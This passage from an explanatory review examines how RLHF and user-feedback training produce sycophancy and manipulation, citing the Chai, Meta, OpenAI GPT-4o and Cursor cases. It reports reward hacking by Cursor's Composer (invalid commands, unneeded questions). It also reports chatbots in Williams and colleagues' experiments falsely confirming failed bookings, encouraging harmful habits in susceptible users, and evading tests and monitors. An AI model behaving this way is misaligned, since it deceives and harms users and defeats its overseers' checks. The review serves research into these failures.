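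The missing text doesn't fully explain the results. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, whose training had cut short roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who defend leaving out the passage as a realistic model of people who have no time to check a long document. Some real oversight is like that, but in the 2024 paper they presented their setup as standard practice and did not mention the omission. The paper's human results still show that people can become worse at judging a model after it has trained on a flawed reward, but they are weak evidence that ordinary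 RLHF usually has this effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's replies earned the top satisfaction rating. But in a simulated marketplace, the model made more unverified claims and did more "paltering", which means misleading people with literally true statements.

### Length, formatting and confidence

Raters' preference for longer replies can be very slight. In the comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, preferred replies averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work by Eisenstein and colleagues in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards length in the preference data.

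Some of this preference is reasonable, because people often rate thorough explanations above vague ones, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. To catch reward models that simply favour length, *BiasReducer* (2026) collects real comparisons in which the person preferred the shorter reply, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length or formatting will get these comparisons wrong.

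Reward models often exaggerate people's tastes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and AI judges chose the more structured reply 89.5% of the time and the wordier one 60.1% of the time. Across all the biases tested, including jargon and vagueness, their choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. Noisy labels may partly explain this. When Wu reversed half the labels, leaving them with no information about quality, the correlation between a reply's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

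Developers can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that an older reward model scores wordy answers higher, while some of the best current ones score them lower than equally correct, concise answers.

Confident wording is harder to deal with, because confidence is useful information when the speaker has good grounds for it. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research in which evaluators approved flawed replies that sounded assertive. A rater who can't check the facts may have to rely mostly on tone.

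### When raters disagree

Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose reply A and 40 choose B. Perhaps everyone slightly prefers A but often picks B by mistake, or perhaps 60 people firmly want A and 40 firmly want B. The reward model learns the same scores in both cases, and strong optimisation can then train the language model to almost never give B. That is a good result if the disagreement was noise, but if it reflected the raters' values, 40 of them don't get the reply they wanted.

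Asking the same people again would separate the two cases. The firm raters would all repeat their answers, while raters who each choose A with a probability of 60% would match their earlier choice only 52% of the time. Most preference datasets don't include such repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding them, along with reworded questions and replies in a different order. They distinguish four things that a recorded answer may represent:

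| What lies behind the answer | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| No real opinion, only an answer given because the task required one | Discard it or give it less weight |
| A preference formed on the spot, which depends on wording or context | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| A fault in the measurement, such as raters reading "helpful" differently | Fix the question or screen the raters |
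| A settled preference | Train on it, and represent real differences between people |

Repeating questions can show whether each rater is consistent, but not whether raters understand the questions in the same way. One rater may consistently take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Both will look reliable, and their disagreement will look like a difference in values, even though clearer instructions might have removed it.

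In an analysis of two public datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators. This reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly cancel out, so inconsistent raters evidently lean in a particular direction. The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily right, though, because the people removed may also have different values from the others.

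Other research that Wu cites found that preferences diverged in over 30% of examples, mostly for systematic reasons rather than by chance. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking whether changes in the rater's state are another cause.

### Guidelines, expertise and time

Guidelines should help most when raters can see a fault but don't know that it matters. For example, a developer can show raters examples of flattery and tell them to mark it down. Guidelines can also define "helpful". But they can't help raters recognise a false claim they believe, or find a bug in a program within a few minutes. None of the experiments above compared different guidelines, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

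Expertise and incentives weren't enough to ensure accurate judgements in Wen and colleagues' study. In a pilot for the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Their verdicts correlated more strongly with one another's (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). Experts who use the same shortcuts will make the same mistakes, and a majority vote will preserve them. This is an exception to Lambert's rule of thumb that human judgements are noisy but have little bias.

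More time appears to help. The reading task's answer key came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit, which is too expensive for most training data. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether answers were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. But the study did not vary the time limit or the evaluators' skill, so it can't show how much extra time or evaluator training a developer should pay for.

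AI judges can also be sycophantic, although they don't get tired. Wu asked fifteen models to compare replies and then pressed them to change their verdicts. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median model changed its verdict 91.4% of the time.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, so they concluded that earlier training probably contributed to sycophancy along with preference training. Many researchers drew a less cautious conclusion from the results, that preference training causes sycophancy.

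In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. Higher percentages mean more sycophancy, and on the opinion test, 50% is neutral.

| Test | Model | After pre-training | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
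| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Indulges the user when giving advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. On the advice test, nearly all of the increase came from training on example answers. OLMo 3's largest late increase, on the opinion test, came from training on tasks with checkable answers. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training data contributes more to sycophancy than people's preferences do. But many of the example answers were written by stronger AI models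 that had also had preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come indirectly from human ratings.

The best evidence for the other side also comes from OLMo 3. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked factual questions that the model answered correctly, then objected to the answers. The model gave in 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. In half of its preference data, a large model's reply was always preferred to a small model's. The large model happened to be 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. OLMo 3 gave in 35% of the time when trained on these pairs alone, and 0.6% of the time when every label was reversed.

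This experiment shows that preference data can cause sycophancy even when the pairs contain no examples of the assistant caving in to a user. Tülu 3, whose preference data drew on a wider mix of models, became slightly less sycophantic at the same stage. AI judges or fixed rules chose the preferred responses for both models, so neither result is direct evidence about human raters.

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deferring to a claim in the question from abandoning an answer after the user objects. Models with only pre-training already deferred, and gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable stranger's. When a user merely said "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", these models mostly kept their answers, while every later version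 gave in more often. Tülu 3 gave in most often after training on example answers, and less often after preference training.

Later training also makes models more certain of their answers. A claim changes an answer only if its influence exceeds the answer's existing lead over the alternatives. A trained assistant may therefore change its answer less often even though the user's opinion influences it just as much, and it will also hold wrong answers more firmly. Yao and colleagues suspect that counting changed answers has made some models look more independent than they are.

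Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages, where a lineage is the training history of one released model. They wrote the assistant's first answer themselves so that every version had the same answer to defend. In most lineages, models gave in to users before any post-training, and later training made this more common in some cases and less common in others. In OLMo 3, it became much more common when the developers added instruction-style data near the end of pre-training, so a "pre-trained" model may already have learned from examples of assistants. Post-training largely determined which questions a model gave in on.

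These results fit Shapira and colleagues' account, in which preference training strengthens or weakens a model's existing sycophancy depending on the data. They count against the view that preference training creates sycophancy from nothing. Human raters lean modestly towards agreement, which is one way the data can strengthen sycophancy.

The preference for replies that confirm a user's beliefs may be stronger when people rate replies to their own questions. An annotator usually judges someone else's conversation and may not share that person's mistaken belief, while a user who holds the belief has more reason to prefer the reply that confirms it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic, but they have not tested this.

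## What happened when companies trained chatbots on users' reactions?

Shapira and colleagues could only conjecture that people reward agreement more readily in their own conversations, but companies already train chatbots on reactions from such conversations. Chai, Meta and OpenAI have each described the results. All three got more of the reaction they wanted, along with side effects they hadn't planned. OpenAI released its model even though some of its staff had noticed the side effects.

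### Chai and longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company used its customers' behaviour to make the bots more engaging. The researchers assumed that a captivating reply keeps people talking and brings them back, so engagement was itself the goal. Hiring annotators would have been slow and expensive, and Chai thought they would struggle to rank replies by how engaging the replies were.

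The chatbot was a version of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue made it bland. Chai then trained small reward models on records of its users' conversations. One predicted whether the user would send another message after a given reply, and another predicted whether the user would press the retry button to get a different reply.

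Chai labelled these records automatically. If a conversation contained ten replies, its basic rule counted the last as a failure and the other nine as successes. The rule made no distinction between users who left because they were bored and users who went to bed, and it counted even a warm goodbye as a failure, because nothing followed it.

Chai used the scores to choose among replies, without retraining the chatbot. The app drafted four replies and sent the highest-scoring one, a method called best-of-N selection. With a reward model trained on 24 million examples, conversations were about 50% longer. Ten times as much training data added about 11 percentage points to that improvement, compared with 5 for a reward model ten times as large. Drafting sixteen replies instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but Chai kept to four because of the cost and because an extra second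 of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

For thirty days, Chai gave separate groups of new users either the plain chatbot or the chatbot with one of three reward models. The changes below are relative to the plain chatbot.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
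| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The continuation model lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. The retry model barely lengthened them, yet its gain in retention was twice as large. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so that gap is probably real, but the combined model's lead over the retry model could be chance. Kleinberg and colleagues' account of moreish content would explain the pattern: a reply can prompt one more message without making the visit worth repeating. Chai's data can't confirm this, but they do count against one simple alternative, that the retry model kept more people by giving them fewer bad replies, because the continuation model reduced retries by just as much.

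The gains in retention also grew over the month, so a test that stopped after a week would have underestimated them.

Chai asked users to rate about 5% of replies with one to four stars. Users gave four stars 84% of the time, so top ratings carried little information. A reward model that picked out four-star replies lengthened conversations by 1.2%, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. One that only avoided one- and two-star replies lengthened them by 9.8%.

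In *Blending Is All You Need*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024) reused Chai's selection method in a system that passed each conversation at random between three small models. The system retained users better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. They concede that retention "may not perfectly align with the metrics that are of true interest", but propose instead to measure the average time each visitor spends. Neither set of experiments measured whether people were better off for the extra time.

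### Meta and the heart button

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a heart. They do this for about 0.1% of replies, mostly when they are chatting for company, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. The heart is often a friendly way to end the conversation. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these hearts into a training reward in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

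They chose the heart after checking how use of three buttons related to retention, which they defined as using Meta AI 8 to 14 days after the first day. A user's odds of staying were 8% higher if the share of first-day replies with a heart was ten percentage points higher. The same difference in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The calculation adjusted for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that hearts measure anything that makes people return. People who liked the chatbot may have both given more hearts and stayed.

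The reward model learned from a million replies, of which 100,000 had hearts. It predicted hearts well but was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals of dangerous requests, because people rarely give a heart to a refusal. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score closely tracked changes in the rate of hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts, so the check couldn't show how reliable the score would be once a chatbot was trained to raise it.

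Meta then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to hearts. Rewards for helpfulness and safety, both based on annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version. Each version answered at least a million prompts from the public.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
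| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Harmless requests refused | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% with the lighter weight and 28% with the heavier one. The true figure for the 9.7% rise could be anywhere from 1% to 19%. The 28% rise is well established, though it amounts to only 280 extra hearts per million replies.

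Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Percentages mean little on a Bradley-Terry scale, but the larger loss, a gap of 0.25, implies that annotators would prefer the original model's reply roughly 56% of the time. This loss is moderate, but it doesn't fit the claim in the paper's opening summary that hearts rose by up to 28% with helpfulness and safety maintained.

Training for hearts made the replies more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version that weighted hearts more heavily also began saying goodbye before conversations were over, with sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. In the training data, replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to get a heart, because people tend to give hearts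 at the end of a pleasant chat. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

Chai's rule would have counted the same goodbyes as failures, whereas the other company's signal favoured them. Both companies wanted satisfied users who come back, and both had evidence linking their signal to retention. Such a link is evidently not enough to show which behaviour serves users.

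Meta partly contained the problem by keeping the weight on the heart reward low. At that weight, the model did not repeat itself, but the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled. Han and colleagues suggest counting the heart reward only when the helpfulness score is also high, so that a goodbye would be rewarded only where the user expects one.

### Are users a better authority than annotators?

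Meta argues for training on heart reactions because, in its view, conventional RLHF serves the wrong people. According to Han and colleagues, it pursues "proxy preferences defined by researchers rather than authentic signals of the end user". Annotators follow the developer's guidelines and don't share the goals, circumstances and values of the product's many users. For example, an annotator may admire a thorough answer when the user needed one line.

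This argument is convincing on purpose and taste, because users know why they asked. It is less convincing on accuracy and safety. People often ask a question because they don't know the answer, which makes the reply hard for them to check, so it is unsurprising that Meta's reward model learned little about truth. Hearts also come from a narrow set of conversations. Someone who gets the right train time and closes the app leaves no heart, and the reward model counts the reply as a failure.

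Han and colleagues accept that hearts are only a proxy, and they recommend using the heart score to approve releases only alongside checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. They kept the annotators' rewards at full weight in every version, and users' reactions mostly changed the chatbot's tone within the limits the annotators set.

Meta's experiment doesn't settle Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, because Han and colleagues measured a more positive tone, and a model can correct someone in a warm tone.

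### OpenAI's April 2025 update

OpenAI's use of user feedback affected far more people, since about 500 million used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that by that spring, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure inside the company.

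Engineers built many candidates for the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. They kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and tried these on a sample of users. A version that staff called HH performed best. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, then gave HH what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge how it comes across. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team found HH too prone to prolonging conversations and validating the user, and opened an internal discussion channel about sycophancy.

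In OpenAI's milder account, some testers thought the model felt slightly off, some were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The difference matters because ignoring a specific warning is harder to excuse than ignoring a vague one. In both accounts, the company weighed the testers' unease against good test scores and favourable A/B results, and chose to launch.

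OpenAI finished releasing the HH update on Friday 25 April. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them excessively. When one asked mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

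The complaints about HH came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so they don't prove that most people disliked it. Many others might still have picked its replies in a side-by-side comparison.

### What caused the flattery?

OpenAI could establish from its own records what it had changed and how it had decided to launch the update. The update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests required before release measured it. Managers launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well, and OpenAI now says that decision was wrong.

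OpenAI was less sure why the model had become so flattering. It believed the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations make sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. Measuring the contribution of the thumbs data would require retraining the model without it and changing nothing else, and OpenAI's post describes no such comparison.

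OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, was more definite and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries likewise report that staff traced the problem to the weight given to exchanges that users had liked. But thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had added the reward based on them only in April, and the late-March version it restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said so when he complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates.

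Part of the explanation may be that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' preferences well before April. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a method that staff called LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed people two replies side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily this way were hardly better at science or reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where people compare replies from two unnamed models. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

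The release test also shared a weakness with the training. If users favour flattery, they reward it with thumbs-up ratings during training, and the flattering model then scores higher in an A/B test. The test doesn't independently confirm the training result, because both reflect the same preference. Only evidence from another source could have revealed the fault, and the testers had supplied some of that evidence.

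OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early and announce even minor updates. In its shorter statement, OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction but did not explain how it would measure this.

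### Usage and safety after the rollback

Despite these promises, there was still a commercial reason to train on users' reactions. One person who had worked on GPT-4o told Schechner and colleagues that user signals had produced a "'wow' bump" in daily use. OpenAI says that after the rollback it adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less agreeable. Many users found it cold, some felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

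In October, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told all employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. In December, with Google's Gemini gaining ground, Altman ordered staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and wrote that it should top rankings such as LM Arena.

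A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. Hannah Wong, another company spokesperson, defended the attention to return visits by saying they show "ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Cunningham defends engagement-ranked feeds in a similar way. But HH also counts as useful by this measure, because people came back to it more often.

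Some of OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT suggest that usage was not its only concern. Outside psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, and ChatGPT began to suggest breaks during long sessions. These changes were partly a response to serious harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Some doctors think constant agreement can worsen delusions, while OpenAI and others say it is unclear how many of these people would have become ill anyway. It would be even harder to separate the effects of training the model on users' reactions from the effects of everything else about it.

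OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, publicly citing dwindling use, with only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users choosing the model each day. In internal meetings, officials also said the company had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain, according to To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a licensed copy of a Wall Street Journal report. The same report credits GPT-4o with big jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025.

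### Coding tools

Programmers can run the code a tool gives them, so their reactions ought to be a better guide to quality. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature predicts the programmer's next change and suggests it. The programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the feature on which suggestions programmers accept and reject.

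In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance gets -0.15. Training therefore pushes Tab to show a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is at least 25%. Chai's system always sent one of its four drafts, so it couldn't choose to send nothing.

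The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because older data come from suggestions it may no longer make. Cursor takes 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next round of training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and were interrupted about a fifth less often.

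Acceptance is still a proxy for usefulness. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company first aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for Copilot, a rival tool, but realised that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. It then began to count how many accepted characters stay in the code. Trivial suggestions do less to raise that count, and programmers have time to find out whether the code works before deciding to keep it.

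Cursor has since applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release an improved version as often as every five hours. In A/B tests, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.3% more often, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer began issuing them on tasks it was likely to fail and avoided a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so Composer could avoid a bad score by asking a clarifying question instead of editing. Cursor changed the reward because Composer's rate of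 editing would otherwise have fallen steeply.

Cursor's engineers argue that real users make such tricks easier to catch. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, but people with work to finish notice when a tool stops helping, so each attempted hack shows the engineers something to fix. The argument is reasonable for faults that get in users' way, although Cursor caught the unnecessary questions through its own monitoring. User reactions wouldn't have exposed HH during its A/B test, because the users in that test liked the faulty model.

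Programmers also miss faults, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did, and a security hole can stay in accepted code for years. But coding tools often get a second, more reliable signal when the program fails or the programmer deletes the edit. By contrast, someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job may never find out what the better answer would have been.

Cursor expects this advantage to grow. As agents take on longer tasks, people will react less often, but they will judge a finished piece of work rather than a single edit.

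### OpenAI's stated policy in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI took steps to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" in ChatGPT's replies, according to TechRadar's *Its most distinguishing characteristic is its humanity* (2026). Rewarding a chatbot for continued conversation, as Chai did, would favour phrases that hint at more to come, but ChatGPT's phrasing could have other causes.

That month, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also stated an intention to optimise replies for users' benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This wording still allows training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and even return visits, as long as the extra use is good for people. OpenAI therefore needs some way to tell beneficial time from non-beneficial time beyond users' preferences and return visits, since HH did well on both.

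## Can a system win approval by exploiting or changing the person who rates it?

A person's rating of a reply depends on the reply, but also on what the person can see, what they hoped to hear and what they have come to want. A chatbot's score can therefore rise because its help has improved or because it has taken advantage of the person. This can happen without any plan to deceive, because replies vary at random and training makes the ones that earn approval more common, including those that earn it for bad reasons.

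A system can hide its failures, for example by telling a customer that it has booked a flight when the booking failed. It can find susceptible people and tell them what they want to hear, while giving everyone else good advice. It can also change what people want, so that they are easier to please. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes feedback gaming, which exploits a flaw in someone's judgement, from feedback tampering, which changes the person more deeply. Hiding failures and finding susceptible people are forms of gaming, and experiments with simulated users have produced both. The case that systems can tamper with feedback rests mostly on theory and toy simulations.

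### Why targeting pays

Suppose 2% of a chatbot's users want validation and the other 98% want honest advice. The figures below are invented and show average approval from 0 to 1.

| | The 2% | The 98% | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for all | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.794 |
| Validation for all | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.410 |
| Validation for the 2% only | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.802 |

Validating everyone would halve approval, and the company would notice at once. Validating only the 2% would raise the average by 0.008, which would look like a slight improvement in an A/B test. With ten million users, 200,000 people would get bad advice.

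Targeting works only if the chatbot can tell susceptible users from the others. In this example, validating a susceptible user gains 0.4 and validating anyone else loses 0.4, so more than half of the users it validates must be susceptible. Suppose a certain tone appears in messages from 90% of the susceptible users and 1% of the others. If the chatbot validates everyone who uses that tone, 65% of them are susceptible, and targeting scores higher than giving everyone honest advice. If 5% of the others use the tone, only 27% are susceptible, and honest advice for everyone scores higher. Being rare therefore partly protects susceptible people, but a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations has much better information than tone for identifying them.

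Annotators are harder to target because a model usually knows nothing about the one who will judge it, as Williams and colleagues point out. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested whether a model would learn such strategies in training without anyone pointing them out. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training, and used another model to write roughly 130,000 opening situations in four settings.

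| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user feels drawn to a harmful habit, such as gambling, drug use or violence | Encourage it |
| Booking | The booking tool always fails, and the user can't see the error | Report success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks |
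| Politics | The user's question reveals their opinions | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

In each round, a second language model played the user in conversations with new openings and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both with KTO, the method for learning from single ratings, and then began another round with the new version.

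At first, every simulated user gave exploitable ratings. The original model behaved well in nearly all cases outside the advice setting, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. One reply praised a pharmacist's plan to pay for lottery tickets by selling medicine from work. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

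In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, most users rewarded good advice. The chatbot received background notes that described susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on it and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while advising everyone else properly. It treated the susceptible users about as badly as it did when they made up a much larger share.

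*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a blog post by researchers summarising their paper, suggests that the number of exploitable ratings matters more than their share. The post argues that a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. If so, a popular product is at greater risk than a small one, because 2% of its users would supply far more exploitable ratings.

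The chatbot can learn whom to exploit even when the notes don't mention gullibility. In one version, half the users were susceptible, and the notes differed only in saying that these users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to exploit the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes called them gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the safety-trained model more careful.

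When the openings were identical, the chatbot could learn about users only from the conversation itself, and it made many mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with other users. At those rates, if only 2% of users were susceptible, about 93% of the people it treated badly would be ordinary users. Under the invented ratings above, behaving this way would not raise the chatbot's overall rating. The 2% result therefore depends on the chatbot having good information about its users.

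### Why standard tests missed it

Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a standard test for toxic language. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on exploitable ratings. The therapy model trained with 2% susceptible users showed no difference from the original model.

The prompts in these tests don't describe a susceptible user, so they never set off the behaviour. Security researchers use the term "backdoor" for behaviour that appears only after a particular cue. An attacker normally plants a backdoor, but here ordinary training on ratings produced one.

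A reader of the blog post asked whether the tests would reveal the harm if the prompts included such a user. The reply predicted much more sycophantic and toxic answers, but nobody had yet run that test. A company could also inspect conversations from its own training data, which would contain the relevant cues, but outside testers usually can't see those conversations.

### Safety data and filters

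Adding standard safety examples to the training hardly reduced the therapy chatbot's harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Its scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests improved, however, so a developer who relied on those scores would have become more confident in a model that was hardly any safer.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but none of the versions they tried was clearly the best, and the filter failed in two ways.

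In the therapy setting, the filter detected most of the harm and by the end was rejecting almost every conversation, but the chatbot still became harmful. Among the replies that passed the filter, slightly more indulgent ones earned higher ratings, and training extended that trend to replies much worse than any of the good examples the chatbot had learned from. Removing every plainly harmful example may therefore not be enough to prevent harmful behaviour.

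In the booking setting, the filter removed false confirmations, so the chatbot learned instead to discourage people from booking, with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" The filter let many of these replies through, although it had access to the failed bookings and its instructions described hiding an error as deception.

The filter was more useful for checking finished replies. It could have blocked most of the harmful replies in the therapy and politics settings before a user saw them, but subtle steering in the other two settings would still have reached people.

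When the researchers prompted a trained therapy model to reason in private before replying, its reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They had never trained it on written reasoning. A monitor that checked only for stated ill intent would have missed most of these cases.

### How far the results reach

These experiments show that a common kind of training can produce targeted harm when some ratings reward it, but not how often real people give such ratings. The researchers wrote the instructions that made simulated users exploitable, and they concede that parts of the design are unrealistic. The booking tool never worked. In the advice setting, simulated users who did the harmful thing enjoyed it and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards, whereas real users may suffer the consequences and come back angry.

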